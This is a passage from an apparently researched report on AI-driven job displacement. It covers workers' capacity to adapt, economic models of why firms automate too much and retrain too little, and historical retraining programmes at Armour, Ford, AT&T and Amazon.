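For the skills measure, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between the skills of occupations $i$ and $j$, $E_j$ the number of people in occupation $j$, and $g_j$ its projected growth from 2024 to 2034. The transferability of occupation $i$ is then

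$$T_i = \frac{\sum_j E_j\,(1+g_j)\,s_{ij}}{\sum_j E_j\,(1+g_j)}$$

Manning and Aguirre convert each of the four measures into a z-score, the number of standard deviations an occupation is above or below the average. They reverse the sign for age, average the four scores, and rank occupations by the result. A score of 22 means that the typical worker in the occupation is better placed than 22 per cent of American workers.

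Occupations that are more exposed to AI tend to have higher adaptive capacity, with a correlation of about 0.5, mainly because their workers have more savings. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity and 6.1 million, or 4.2 per cent of the workforce, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity. The table gives examples from the most exposed quarter.

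| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity (0–100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
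| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

About 86 per cent of the 6.1 million are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The first three occupations in the table account for about 5 million of the 6.1 million. The cut-off score of 25 is somewhat arbitrary. Receptionists, translators, tax preparers and insurance claims clerks all score 29 or 30, and including them would raise the total to about 7.4 million.

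The vulnerable workers are spread quite evenly across the country, unlike the car workers whom robots displaced. They make up between 3.1 and 5.2 per cent of workers in nine out of ten urban areas. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and state governments employ many clerks. San Jose, in Silicon Valley, has one of the lower shares, at 2.9 per cent. Aid aimed at particular regions would therefore miss most of these workers, and the employer that automates may well be a public body rather than a company in the places with the highest shares.

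The index measures how hard job loss would be, not how likely it is, and the payroll data do not yet show experienced clerks losing their jobs in large numbers. In Denmark, clerical work was one of the fields that chatbot users moved into. The people who have fallen behind so far are young, and the index is badly suited to them. An occupation with few workers over 55 counts as more adaptable, so a field full of recent graduates scores well on age. The index is also based on people who already have jobs, and it uses the savings of the typical worker in an occupation, who may be decades older than a new graduate looking for a first job.

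Averages also hide differences among experienced workers. Manning and colleagues contrast a 30-year-old computer network architect in San Francisco who has worked in several industries with a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small firm in a smaller market, yet both get the same score. The score also weights its four measures equally, although nobody has shown that they matter equally.

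A larger problem is that the evidence behind the index comes mostly from local events such as plant closures, after which similar jobs still existed elsewhere. A secretary who loses her job today might become a receptionist or a payroll clerk. But if AI takes over much of the work in all three occupations at once, the jobs that best match her skills will disappear along with her own.

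## Economic models of why firms automate too much and retrain too little

Economists have built mathematical models to study why employers may go ahead with using AI to remove many similar jobs at once, even though people who lose their pay buy less. These models show what would follow if firms, workers and customers behaved in certain ways, so their conclusions depend heavily on how realistic those assumptions are. They do not measure how much firms automate in practice.

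Economists call automation excessive when the last tasks a firm automates cost society more than they save, even if automating them is profitable for the firm. One cause is the loss of worker rents that Acemoglu and Restrepo studied. Others involve customers, credit and how firms decide whom to train.

### Lost customers

When an insurer replaces a claims clerk with software, it keeps everything it saves on her pay. She then spends less, and other businesses bear most of the lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model this problem in an industry with $N$ identical firms.

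Every job in the model is a single task. A worker does it for a wage $w$ and AI does it at a cost $c$, so automating it saves $s = w - c$. Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a share $a$ of its tasks, fitting AI into the next one costs $k \times a$. Workers spend a share $m$ of their income on the industry's product, and displaced workers recover a share $\rho$ of their old pay from new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore removes

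$$\ell = m(1-\rho)w$$

from the industry's sales. The firms sell equal amounts at the same price, so the firm that automated the task loses only $\ell/N$. Owners spend none of their profits in the industry, at least in the basic version.

Compared with an industry that automates nothing, firm $i$'s profit, per job it started with, changes by

$$\Delta\pi_i = s\,a_i - \frac{k}{2}a_i^2 - \frac{\ell}{N}\,(a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_N)$$

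The firm keeps automating until the saving on the next task equals the cost of integrating it plus the firm's own share of the lost sales. If the firms decided together, they would count all of the lost sales:

$$a_{\text{alone}} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k} \qquad\qquad a_{\text{together}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

The first formula does not include rivals' choices, so a firm's most profitable choice is the same whatever its rivals do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy.

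Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with seven firms, a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3 and $k = 1$. Workers spend half their income on the industry's product, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their pay. Automating a task saves the firm 0.7. The displaced worker loses 0.7 in income and so spends 0.35 less on the industry's product, and the firm bears a seventh of that loss, or 0.05. Each firm therefore automates 65 per cent of its tasks, but if the firms decided together, they would choose 35 per cent. The table gives the resulting profits for one firm, as a fraction of a worker's wage.

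| What happens | This firm automates | Its six rivals automate | Change in this firm's profit per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone holds back | 35% | 35% | +0.061 |
| This firm breaks ranks | 65% | 35% | +0.106 |
| Everyone races | 65% | 65% | +0.016 |
| This firm holds back alone | 35% | 65% | −0.029 |

If all firms race to automate, each makes about a quarter of the extra profit it could have had. Workers' total income falls to 55 per cent of its original level, compared with 76 per cent if the firms hold back together. More competition worsens the problem because a monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales that its automation caused. It would stop automating at 35 per cent, while firms in an industry with thousands of competitors would go to nearly 70 per cent.

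### Why a pact unravels, and when it might hold

The seven firms could sign an agreement to stop at 35 per cent. But any firm that broke it would raise its gain from 0.061 to 0.106, while the gain for each of the other six would fall to 0.046. Each of those six would then have the same reason to leave.

A smaller pact has the same weakness. Six firms acting together would choose to automate 40 per cent of their tasks and gain about 0.048 each. The seventh would automate 65 per cent and gain 0.091, more than it would get by joining. So every firm would like the others to form a pact while it stays outside. Discussion among the firms does not help, because they already understand the problem and each still does better by automating.

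In real industries the same firms compete year after year, so they could threaten to retaliate against one that automates too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this would work, because a company cannot easily see how much its rivals have automated, retaliation cannot undo an automated department, and excess automation is harder to detect when there are many firms. These reasons are good in an industry with hundreds of employers but weaker in one with seven, because big firms publish their headcounts. Still, a falling headcount doesn't reveal whether software replaced the workers.

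Negotiating with its own staff would not lead a firm to the right level either, because its rivals bear most of the lost sales. Severance pay helps somewhat, since it makes automation more expensive and gives displaced workers money to spend. But to close the gap it would have to replace all the income they lost, which is 0.7 per worker in the example and would use up the firm's entire saving. Sharing profits with staff helps less. A firm that gave its workers a dollar would get back about 7 cents in sales, so no firm would do it voluntarily. Even if the law made every firm give all its profits to workers, firms would still automate 61 per cent of their tasks.

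Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about voluntary restraint. They model businesses such as law firms, design studios and accountants that already use AI and must decide whether to keep a full team of specialists working with it. The team improves the service, so the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales after paying for AI. But the firm must pay the team even when business is slow, while it pays for AI only when it uses it.

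Suppose a firm keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales with a full team, before salaries, and 80 cents with a reduced one. The full team costs $30,000 a month and the reduced one $18,000. Since the extra staff cost $12,000, they pay for themselves only if monthly sales exceed $120,000. If every firm in town keeps its full team, their staff spend enough locally to give each firm sales of $124,000, and each earns $81,600. If every firm cuts its team, sales are $116,000 and each earns $74,800. A firm that rebuilt its team alone would earn slightly less, $74,400. (These figures are invented, but they follow Banerjee and Wang's formulas.)

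An industry can remain stable with full teams or without them. Once every firm has a full team, none gains by cutting it, so firms would keep to a pact without outside enforcement. Once the teams have gone, they are hard to restore because no firm wants to rebuild first. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay into a fund for firms that keep their teams. The payments would cost the public nothing and would end once all the teams had returned. They also find that if too few teams were left, rebuilding would no longer be worth the cost of recruiting and training.

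Which model fits an industry depends on whether its firms earn a better margin by keeping people. That seems plausible for an architect's practice, where clients pay for judgement, and less so for a call centre whose callers only want a refund. Neither pair of economists tests this with data. Even in the more hopeful case, a company can't restore the lost demand unless the other employers in town act too.

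### A tax on each automated task

An automation tax makes the firm pay for the sales it takes from others. A firm already bears $\ell/N$ of the loss, so the tax on each automated task should be the rest:

$$\tau = \ell - \frac{\ell}{N} = \ell\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

In the example this is 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30. The firm now saves 0.40 instead of 0.70 on each task and still loses 0.05 in sales, so it stops at 35 per cent, the level the firms would have chosen together.

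Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare the tax with five other remedies and find that none of the five closes the gap. A tax on profits leaves the decision unchanged, because a firm that keeps 75 per cent of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. A universal basic income protects living standards, but it raises sales by the same amount however much a firm automates, so it gives the firm no reason to slow down. Retraining and wage insurance shrink the gap by raising the share of pay that displaced workers recover, but they would close it only if those workers recovered all their pay. Profit-sharing and bargaining fall short for the reasons above.

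Who gains from the tax depends on where the money goes. If the government returned all the revenue, 0.105 per job in the example, to the firms, each would gain 0.061, the same as under a successful pact. If the money left the industry, each firm would end up 0.044 worse off than before anyone automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the money on displaced workers. By their formulas, paying it to them directly would allow a lower tax of 0.21, because these workers would then spend more. Firms would automate about 46 per cent of their tasks, and workers' income would be 78 per cent of its original level instead of 55 per cent. The result would be better overall than having no tax, but owners would have a reason to oppose it because each firm would gain only 0.008, half as much as without the tax.

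The tax authority would also need to know how many tasks each firm had automated, but unlike a rival firm, it could demand payroll and purchasing records.

### How large the loss of customers could be

In February 2026 Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI layoffs led to 10 per cent unemployment by 2028, and share prices fell. Albrecht complained in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that such arguments keep fooling clever people, though almost no economists. MacDonell, quoted by the financial site Finviz, gave the standard objection that any money a firm saves goes to somebody, who will probably spend or invest it. If that isn't enough, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can cut interest rates.

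Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that owners' spending helps less than it seems. If owners in the example spent half their profits on the industry's product, as workers do with their wages, firms would still automate 61 per cent of their tasks. The last tasks a firm automates are the hardest, and the cost of integrating AI into them uses up most of the saving, so owners have little extra to spend. Without integration costs, the problem would disappear if owners spent half their profits this way.

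A more basic weakness is that the model contains only one industry. It counts money that owners spend elsewhere as lost, although that money buys another industry's goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that adding industries would make matters worse, because layoffs in one would reduce sales in all of them. They would, but owners would also spend their profits across those industries. The net loss of sales in the whole economy would be the difference between what workers would have spent and what owners spend.

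*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models an economy in which workers spend everything they earn, while the rich save more of each extra dollar. Fornaro and Wolf suppose that AI raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 per cent and lets the economy produce 10 per cent more. If the central bank kept inflation-adjusted interest rates fixed, their formula implies that output would fall by about 7 per cent, since people would buy less. If the central bank instead cut or raised rates as needed to keep everyone employed, output would boom, and workers would consume less at first but eventually more than before.

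This is a strong objection to treating an automation tax as the only cure, because central banks already have the job of managing total spending. Fornaro and Wolf identify two limits on what central banks can do. In the early years, full employment requires lower real wages, and since employers rarely cut money wages, prices have to rise instead. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero, which central banks can't easily set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest subsidising jobs or cutting taxes on labour as well, though they do not predict a slump. A rate cut also raises spending in general, so it may do little for a 56-year-old clerk whose skills employers no longer want.

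Another objection is that the totals for profits and wages leave out what buyers gain from lower prices. In the basic model, a task yields the same output whether a person or AI does it, so the industry makes as much as before and sells it for less. The price drops by 0.23 when every firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks, and part of what firms lose is therefore a gain for anyone who still has money to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their totals understate the benefit of lower prices when AI produces more per task than people do. Their claim that the race hurts both owners and workers is therefore about incomes, and living standards might fall less than incomes do.

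They do not accept that better AI would solve the problem by making everyone richer. If AI also raises output, each firm automates more, hoping to take customers from its rivals. Because every firm does this, none gains market share, and the tax would have to be higher than 0.30. Falling wages would solve only part of the problem. If pay in the example dropped by a fifth, firms would automate 46 per cent of their tasks, compared with 22 per cent if they counted all the lost sales. The gap would be smaller than before the pay cut, mainly because workers would have less income to lose.

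The result depends most on how much of their pay displaced workers recover. If they moved into better-paid jobs, each automated task would add to the industry's sales. Most of that benefit would go to rivals, so firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. If displaced workers ended up earning 20 per cent more than before, for example, firms would automate 71 per cent of tasks when 80 per cent would be best for them together. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses, and that there is little sign yet that AI will be different.

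The evidence on individual workers supports the direction of the models' prediction but not its size. Bessen and colleagues' results imply that Dutch workers pushed out by automation lost at least half a year's pay over five years, so they may have recovered up to about 90 per cent of their earnings. Replacing the assumed recovery rate of 30 per cent with 90 per cent shrinks the gap between how much firms automate and how much they would choose to automate together from 30 percentage points to about 4. Even the tenth of Swedish workers who lost most after their workplaces closed kept about 71 per cent of their earnings over seven years, which gives a gap of about 12 points. For the recovery rate to fall to 30 per cent, AI would have to close off the jobs that displaced workers usually move into. That could happen, but there is no sign of it in the payroll records yet.

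Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement is not yet large enough for the effect they describe to be easy to see. They suggest looking for mass layoffs together with falling profits, because cost-cutting technology ought to raise profits.

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, shows that a country's total consumption can fall even if prices adjust freely and no firm lacks customers. It falls if AI replaces many low-skill tasks, makes it harder to move into skilled work, wears out older equipment and enriches only a few owners. It rises if AI makes firms much more productive and more households own a share of the gains. Using rough indicators, Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two outcomes. Many of the model's key numbers are assumptions, so it is a weak basis for predicting whether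 US consumption will rise or fall.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Displaced workers often expect their income to recover. A machinist who retrains as a technician may earn a reasonable wage in four years, but she has rent to pay now, and few banks will lend to her based on a job she doesn't have yet. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue that this difficulty in borrowing makes automation too fast, even if total spending never falls and the government doesn't care about inequality.

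The argument depends on timing. Wages in the automated occupation fall at once, while the gains in output build up slowly as workers move to other jobs. A firm weighs later gains against present costs using the market interest rate. At 5 per cent, for example, it would give up $100 today for $110 next year. A machinist who has used up her savings might need $150 next year to make up for losing $100 today. When the firm automates, she loses wages now in return for later gains, and the firm judges that trade at its own rate instead of hers.

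Beraja and Zorzi think it is unrealistic for a government to pay every displaced worker the right sum at the right time, which would remove any reason to slow automation. Officials would have to know who had lost work to automation and when, and the taxes to fund the payments could push other poor households into the same financial difficulty. They therefore consider a government that can tax automation and encourage people to change occupation but cannot fully make up for the loans that displaced workers are unable to get. In their simple model, such a government can make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off.

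They then fit a more detailed model to US data, including how pay has changed in different occupations since 1980. Automation is half complete after 16 years without a tax and after 22 years with the best tax. That tax starts at about 5 per cent of what firms invest in automation, reaches 7 per cent after a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent more consumption, but in this version other workers lose 0.19 per cent and later generations lose 0.08 per cent. The overall gain is 0.20 per cent.

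That is a modest benefit, a twentieth of the roughly 4 per cent that Beraja and Zorzi (2022) estimated in an earlier draft. They favoured slowing automation in both versions, but the size of the benefit clearly depends on how one builds the model.

Wage supplements could help displaced workers as much as the tax would, but the average worker would need about $20,000 in present value. Paying that to everyone affected would cost far more than the United States budgets for Trade Adjustment Assistance, its program for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Slowing automation spreads the cost across the economy and doesn't require identifying the workers who were displaced.

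Beraja and Zorzi expect the mechanism to matter most for robots, self-checkouts and driverless vehicles, which mainly affect workers with few savings. Language AI tends to affect better-paid people, who can borrow more easily. But Manning and Aguirre found that 6.1 million Americans, mostly clerical workers, are in highly exposed occupations and have little capacity to adapt. The argument may apply to them as well as it does to machinists.

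### What slowing automation would cost

A tax on automation makes the country less productive for a time, but Beraja and Zorzi argue that raising displaced workers' incomes in the early years is worth more than the lost output. They would not tax automation in the long run. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also favour a temporary tax on new technologies, even when those technologies will eventually make everyone better off. They caution that if the tax protects jobs in a shrinking occupation, workers have less reason to leave it, which is an argument for removing the tax sooner.

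*Optimal Taxes and Basic Income During an Episode of Automation* simulates the US economy to find which policy would suit workers best. In the long run, workers would tax capital more heavily than labour to pay for a partial basic income. During the transition, they would do better with lower taxes on capital, although the gain is only 0.7 per cent of consumption. This result does not rule out a charge on automated tasks alone, because capital covers all machines and buildings, including many that make workers more productive. But it suggests that a poorly targeted tax could hurt the people it was meant to protect.

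Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, argue that governments should at first subsidise AI. While office work pays better than manual work, AI narrows the gap by lowering office pay, which makes it easier to redistribute income without discouraging office workers. Once AI is so capable that office workers start considering manual jobs, more AI makes matters worse, and a tax becomes the better policy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that starting pay in jobs exposed to AI had barely moved relative to other jobs by mid-2026, so the United States has probably not reached this point. But Growiec and colleagues leave out unemployment and the years it can take to change occupation, the problems that lead other economists to favour a tax.

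A country that acted alone might also drive automation abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international agreements or a border charge like those some governments use for carbon emissions.

### Who pays for training

Firms might make up for displacing workers by retraining them. Whether a firm does so depends on how much of the benefit it expects to keep. Suppose training costs $C$ and raises the value of a worker's output by $v$ a year for $T$ years. To stop her leaving for a rival, the firm has to raise her pay by $g$ a year. If $q$ is the chance that she stays each year and $r$ is the interest rate, training is profitable when

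$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{q^{t}\,(v-g)}{(1+r)^{t}} > C$$

For example, a $6,000 course might add $5,000 a year to a worker's output for five years, and a pay rise of $3,000 might be enough to keep most people. Before the cost of the course, the firm gains $2,000 for each year she stays. Ignoring interest, if 90 per cent of trained staff stay each year, the firm can expect about $7,400 and will pay for the course. If only 70 per cent stay, it can expect about $3,900 and will not pay. Yet the training adds $25,000 of output in either case, as long as she uses her new skills wherever she works.

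Gary Becker, in *Human Capital* (1964), distinguished skills that are useful only at one firm from skills that are useful anywhere. With perfect competition for workers, other employers would offer a trained worker the full value of her general skills. The pay rise $g$ would then equal $v$, and the firm would gain nothing from training her even if she never left. Becker concluded that workers would pay for general training themselves, usually by accepting lower wages while they learned. An apprentice living with her parents may be able to live on those wages, but a displaced worker with a mortgage often can't. Beraja and Zorzi cite research showing that limits on borrowing affect whether unemployed people retrain.

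In practice many firms do pay for training in general skills. *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998), by Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, offers an explanation, with German apprenticeships as its main example. A firm knows how good its longtime employees are, but rival firms don't, so rivals offer them less than their skills are worth. Their employer can therefore underpay them too and keep the difference, which gives it a reason to train them. In this model, an economy can settle into a pattern where workers rarely quit and firms train a lot, or one where workers quit often and firms train little. In later work, Acemoglu and Pischke showed that anything that narrows pay differences between skilled and unskilled workers, such as a union agreement or a minimum wage, can also lead firms to pay for general training.

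So employers can have good reasons to retrain staff they mean to keep. Cabot Bank needed image balancers, and its proof machine operators could learn the job in a short course. But a firm gains little or nothing by training people it intends to dismiss. The chance that they stay is zero, which makes the left side of the formula zero, and at most the firm might win back a little business. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, with a wage of $40,000, a course that restored a displaced worker's full pay would raise her income by $28,000 a year and the industry's sales by $14,000. In an industry of seven firms, the one that paid for the course would receive $2,000 of those sales. In an industry of 700, it would receive $20.

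Governments can change this calculation by making dismissal expensive. If dismissing the worker in the earlier example cost the firm $8,000, retraining her for a vacant post would be worth $11,900 to the firm even at the lower retention rate, more than the $6,000 it would cost. This works only where there is a vacancy. Expensive dismissal also makes each new employee a bigger commitment, which may discourage hiring, and the clearest losses in AI-exposed occupations so far are among young people whom firms did not hire.

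AI also makes it less worthwhile to train beginners, because a junior job is partly a training course. Suppose a firm pays a new accountant $50,000 a year for work worth $40,000, in the hope that she will become a good senior accountant. Her training costs the firm $10,000 a year. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, the firm is in effect paying $45,000 a year to train her, and the benefit is no larger. The firm will still need senior accountants in ten years, but the cheapest plan is to hire people other firms have trained.

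## What companies have done on their own: case studies and surveys

In the economists' models, firms have little reason to spend money on workers they no longer need. The American meatpacker Armour did so anyway, in what is probably the best-documented scheme of its kind. Economists who worked with the scheme published what happened to the workers.

### Armour's automation fund

The meatpacker Armour closed nine plants in the late 1950s and planned to close six more. Small rural firms with modern equipment and non-union wages were taking its customers, so the big packers were replacing their city plants with smaller, more automated ones in the country. In 1959, an hour before its contract with two unions ran out, Armour signed a new one with a $500,000 fund to retrain and relocate workers who lost their jobs to automation. Time (1959) reported that people saw the fund as a milestone and that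 several other packers accepted similar contracts. Swift refused the new benefits and wanted wage cuts at seven southern plants, so the unions called 18,000 of its workers out on strike.

Even Armour did not act entirely on its own. A committee of four company members, four union members and a neutral chairman ran the fund, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving Productivity* (1971). The committee's job was hard because most of the workers were middle-aged, had little schooling and had spent years at one plant. Only about 10 per cent had a skill that other industries would recognise, and whole plants closed at once, which put hundreds of similar people into the same local job market.

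An early trial of retraining, after Armour's Oklahoma City plant closed, went badly. The committee offered places to 431 workers and 170 applied, but the state employment service judged that only 60 of them would benefit and told the others to look for labouring jobs. Arnold Weber, an economist who ran the committee's retraining programme in Fort Worth, Texas, found this hard to accept. In *How to Retrain the Unemployed*, an essay from the early 1960s, he pointed out that Armour had usefully employed some of the rejected workers for up to 20 years, and that the courses, which included upholstery, typing and cake decorating, did not seem to need much previous education.

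The workers also had to pay part of the cost. The committee covered the first $60 of a course and half of the rest, up to $150, so a worker taking a $240 course had to pay $90. Most states also stopped unemployment benefits for people in daytime classes, because these students were not available for work. Even if a company paid for the whole course, a worker could have nothing to live on while she took it.

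Armour also offered transfers to its other plants. When the Fort Worth plant closed in 1962, three of the 800 workers offered transfers moved permanently. Anyone who moved gave up severance pay, which averaged $2,840 at Fort Worth. Many did not want to leave family and friends, and Black and Latin American workers were particularly reluctant to move to all-white rural towns. The committee then introduced "flowback rights", which let workers try the new plant for a few months and still take the severance pay if they went home. More people moved after that, though the plants differed in other ways too.

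| Plant | Closed | Workers eligible to transfer | Moved permanently | Took a special early pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Worth | 1962 | 800 | 3 | 46 |
| Sioux City | 1963 | about 1,040 | 183 | 54 |
| Kansas City | 1964 | 1,616 | 182 | 68 |
| Omaha | 1968 | 1,230 | 215 | 126 |

The early pension was for people aged 55 to 62 with at least 20 years of service and was 50 per cent larger than the normal one. In Omaha, 42 of the 126 people who took it found another job, and their pension and new wages together almost matched their old earnings. The other 84 either did not look for work or did not find any.

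### Did the retraining work?

Few workers retrained after plant closures. *Plant Closings and Economic Dislocation* (Gordus, Jarley and Ferman, 1981), a review of studies of 27 closures, reports that 16 per cent of the workforce retrained in Fort Worth and 6 per cent in Kansas City. Those who did retrain seemed to benefit. In Fort Worth, 90 per cent of the people who finished a course had a job within a year to 18 months, while 40 per cent of the workers who had not retrained were still unemployed. The gap was smaller in Sioux City, where 20 per cent of retrained workers were out of work after 18 months, against 28 per cent of the rest.

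But nobody knows how the retrained workers would have done without the courses. They averaged 42 years old in both cities, while the whole workforce averaged 49 in Fort Worth and 46 in Sioux City. The courses looked more useful in Fort Worth, where the age gap was wider, which is what would happen if younger workers found jobs faster. Two plants are too few to tell whether age explains the difference.

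The Fort Worth figure also excludes everyone who dropped out. Suppose 100 people start a course, 40 leave because they run out of money, and 54 of the other 60 find work. The programme can report a success rate of 90 per cent, although only 54 of the 100 are known to have found a job. The committee could have avoided both problems by drawing lots among the applicants and comparing those who got a place with those who didn't.

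The closest to a fair comparison of retrained and other workers comes from Kansas City. *Consequences of Plant Closure* (Stern, 1972) used the earnings that employers reported to the Social Security Administration, and adjusted for each worker's age, sex, race, skill, schooling, seniority and previous pay. It found that short courses had not raised earnings significantly. Gordus and colleagues, describing the same research, report that retrained workers earned $303 a year less than similar workers who had gone straight into the local job market. Possible reasons are that the courses led to low-paid occupations and that workers finished them just as the local economy was shrinking. Administrators tried to find out which skills local employers needed, but often had time only to read the job advertisements.

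Transfers did far better than courses. Men who moved to another Armour plant earned $3,093 a year more than those who looked for work locally, and Stern suggested that the government should support such moves. Some of that difference may come from traits the records did not include, such as health or ambition. Still, a transfer has an obvious advantage over a course because it comes with a job, though it depends on the company having vacancies elsewhere.

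### Older, Black and women workers

In *Strategies for the Displaced Worker*, their book about the Armour closures, George Shultz and Weber reported that several well-qualified Black welders in Fort Worth could not find work, although white welders with the same training had little difficulty. They concluded that employers were discriminating. More training would not have solved the welders' problem, because they were already qualified. Retrained Black and Latin American workers also earned consistently less per hour than retrained white workers.

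Women made up about 15 per cent of the workforce in the plants that Shultz and Weber studied, but 35 to 40 per cent of those who retrained. Gordus and colleagues suggest that many courses were for service jobs, which paid too little to attract the main earner in a family. After the Kansas City closure, women earned $2,123 a year less than men of the same age, skill and schooling. In the same calculation, Black workers earned $204 less, and earnings fell by $50 for each additional year of age.

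Older workers and people with little schooling were less likely to retrain. Older workers had fewer working years left to recover the cost, and officials sometimes screened out people from both groups. Both groups were also less likely to transfer. General Foods let workers at one plant keep their seniority if they transferred, but the economist David Lipsky found that those who most needed a transfer were the least likely to accept one.

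Shultz and Weber concluded that job placement should begin before the course ends, because workers who had taken any job rarely left it to look for one that used their new skills. They also concluded that low living allowances led people to drop out, which wasted the money already spent on them. The committee improved the programme over time, and by 1967 the unions had won six months' notice of a closure, up from 90 days in 1961.

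Even so, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that many displaced workers found no job or took a lower-paid one, and blamed this mostly on things the Armour fund could not control. The fund was also limited by its size. If two-thirds of the 800 eligible workers in Fort Worth took severance pay, that alone cost about $1.5 million, three times the fund. Armour is therefore fairly good evidence that a willing company cannot repair the harm with modest money, but weaker evidence about what a company could do with far more. The unions wanted the closures to stop, and asked the government to change tax rules that encouraged companies to replace old plants with automated ones.

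### The Act of 1962

In March 1962 President Kennedy signed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which created the first large federal programme to retrain people who had lost work to automation. Armour played only a small part in the Act's origins. *MDTA*, Kremen's history for the US Department of Labor, mentions Armour's fund as one example of private effort, alongside General Electric, which had spent nearly $40 million on retraining by 1955. The main model for the Act was a state programme in Pennsylvania, which trained 28,000 people in 1958 alone. An education official there suggested a national version to Senator Joseph Clark and drafted the first bill.

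If anything, opponents of retraining used the Armour case more than supporters did. Weber reports that sceptics cited the 170 replies to 431 offers in Oklahoma City as proof that unemployed people did not want to learn. Weber thought workers were reasonably weighing the cost of retraining against the chance of a job afterwards. The results from Fort Worth, Sioux City and Kansas City came too late to influence the law.

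The Act's influence on the fund is easier to trace. The Act paid for courses in full and gave trainees a living allowance for up to 52 weeks. Workers who retrained in Sioux City received about $32 a week, and Shultz and Weber thought it helped them greatly, even though a parent of five got the same as a parent of one. So one of the better results of a company's fund depended partly on public money. The original bill would also have paid for workers to move to places with more jobs, but a Senate committee removed that provision. Given Stern's later finding about transfers, this may have been a mistake.

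### Ford at Milpitas

Ford and the United Auto Workers (UAW) set up a joint training centre in 1982 and first tested it at the Ford assembly plant in Milpitas, California, which closed in May 1983. Long before the closure, workers could use quiet periods on the line to see careers advisers, attend job-search workshops or take courses in subjects such as welding, upholstery and computer repair. Journalists, academics and policymakers praised Milpitas as a model for closing a factory humanely.

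*Rethinking Employee Retraining*, by the historian Johnson-Rogers (2026), is more critical. About 30 per cent of the workers took part in education or training, roughly twice the share in Fort Worth. But just over 60 per cent of those who answered a follow-up survey in 1985 had found other work, and these workers earned an average of $2.33 an hour less than they had at Ford.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and Structural Unemployment* (1986), a study for the US Congress, reported on 5.1 million Americans who, between 1979 and the start of 1984, lost a job they had held for at least three years. About 3.1 million of them, or 61 per cent, had found work by January 1984. The Milpitas result is almost identical, although most of the 5.1 million had no programme like Ford's.

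The comparison is rough because Milpitas workers had had two years to look for a job, while some of the people in the national figures had lost theirs only weeks before. The workers who answered the survey may also have done better or worse than those who didn't. But the published results don't show that the programme helped anybody find work who would not have found it anyway.

Johnson-Rogers argues that the programme succeeded instead at avoiding conflict. By making the closure a joint project of company and union, it turned a political decision about who should bear the cost of foreign competition into a question of each worker's skills. General Motors, whose displaced workers in California had waited months for help in 1982, copied Ford's approach. When it closed a plant in Illinois in 1989, reporters wrote about how little conflict there was.

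This account of what the company gained is plausible. Whether the workers lost anything depends on whether they could have kept the plant open by fighting, at a time when the industry was struggling with imports, high interest rates and falling demand. General Motors and Toyota did show an alternative a few miles away when they reopened the closed Fremont plant in 1984 as a joint venture, staffed mostly by former General Motors workers. Johnson-Rogers sees the same promise of new skills in the retraining that Google and OpenAI now offer to people worried about AI.

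### AT&T, Amazon and Block

Recent company programmes are much larger than Armour's, but the companies have published less about what happened to the people in them.

AT&T, which once replaced its telephone operators with dialling, began a large retraining effort in 2013 as its network moved from hardware to software. John Donovan, then a senior executive at the company, and Cathy Benko of the consultancy Deloitte reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 that AT&T had spent $250 million on the effort and that 140,000 employees were learning skills for new roles. In early 2016, people who were retraining filled half of the company's openings for technology managers and received 47 per cent of promotions in its technology division.

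AT&T then had about 280,000 employees. If half of them were retraining, they would fill about half of the openings even if the courses did nothing. The proportion retraining may have been different among technology staff, but the article did not compare people who retrained with similar people who did not. It also excluded anyone who had already left. By the end of 2024 AT&T had about 141,000 employees, partly because it had given up control of businesses such as DirecTV. The company's published figures do not show how many of the 140,000 people retraining were among those who left.

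Amazon promised in 2019 to spend $700 million on training 100,000 American employees by 2025, and in 2021 it raised the pledge to $1.2 billion and 300,000 people. The pledge set targets for spending and participation, but not for what participants would earn later or how many would keep a job they would otherwise have lost to automation. A warehouse worker who trained as a nurse and left would count towards the target, and so would an office worker who took a course and then lost her job.

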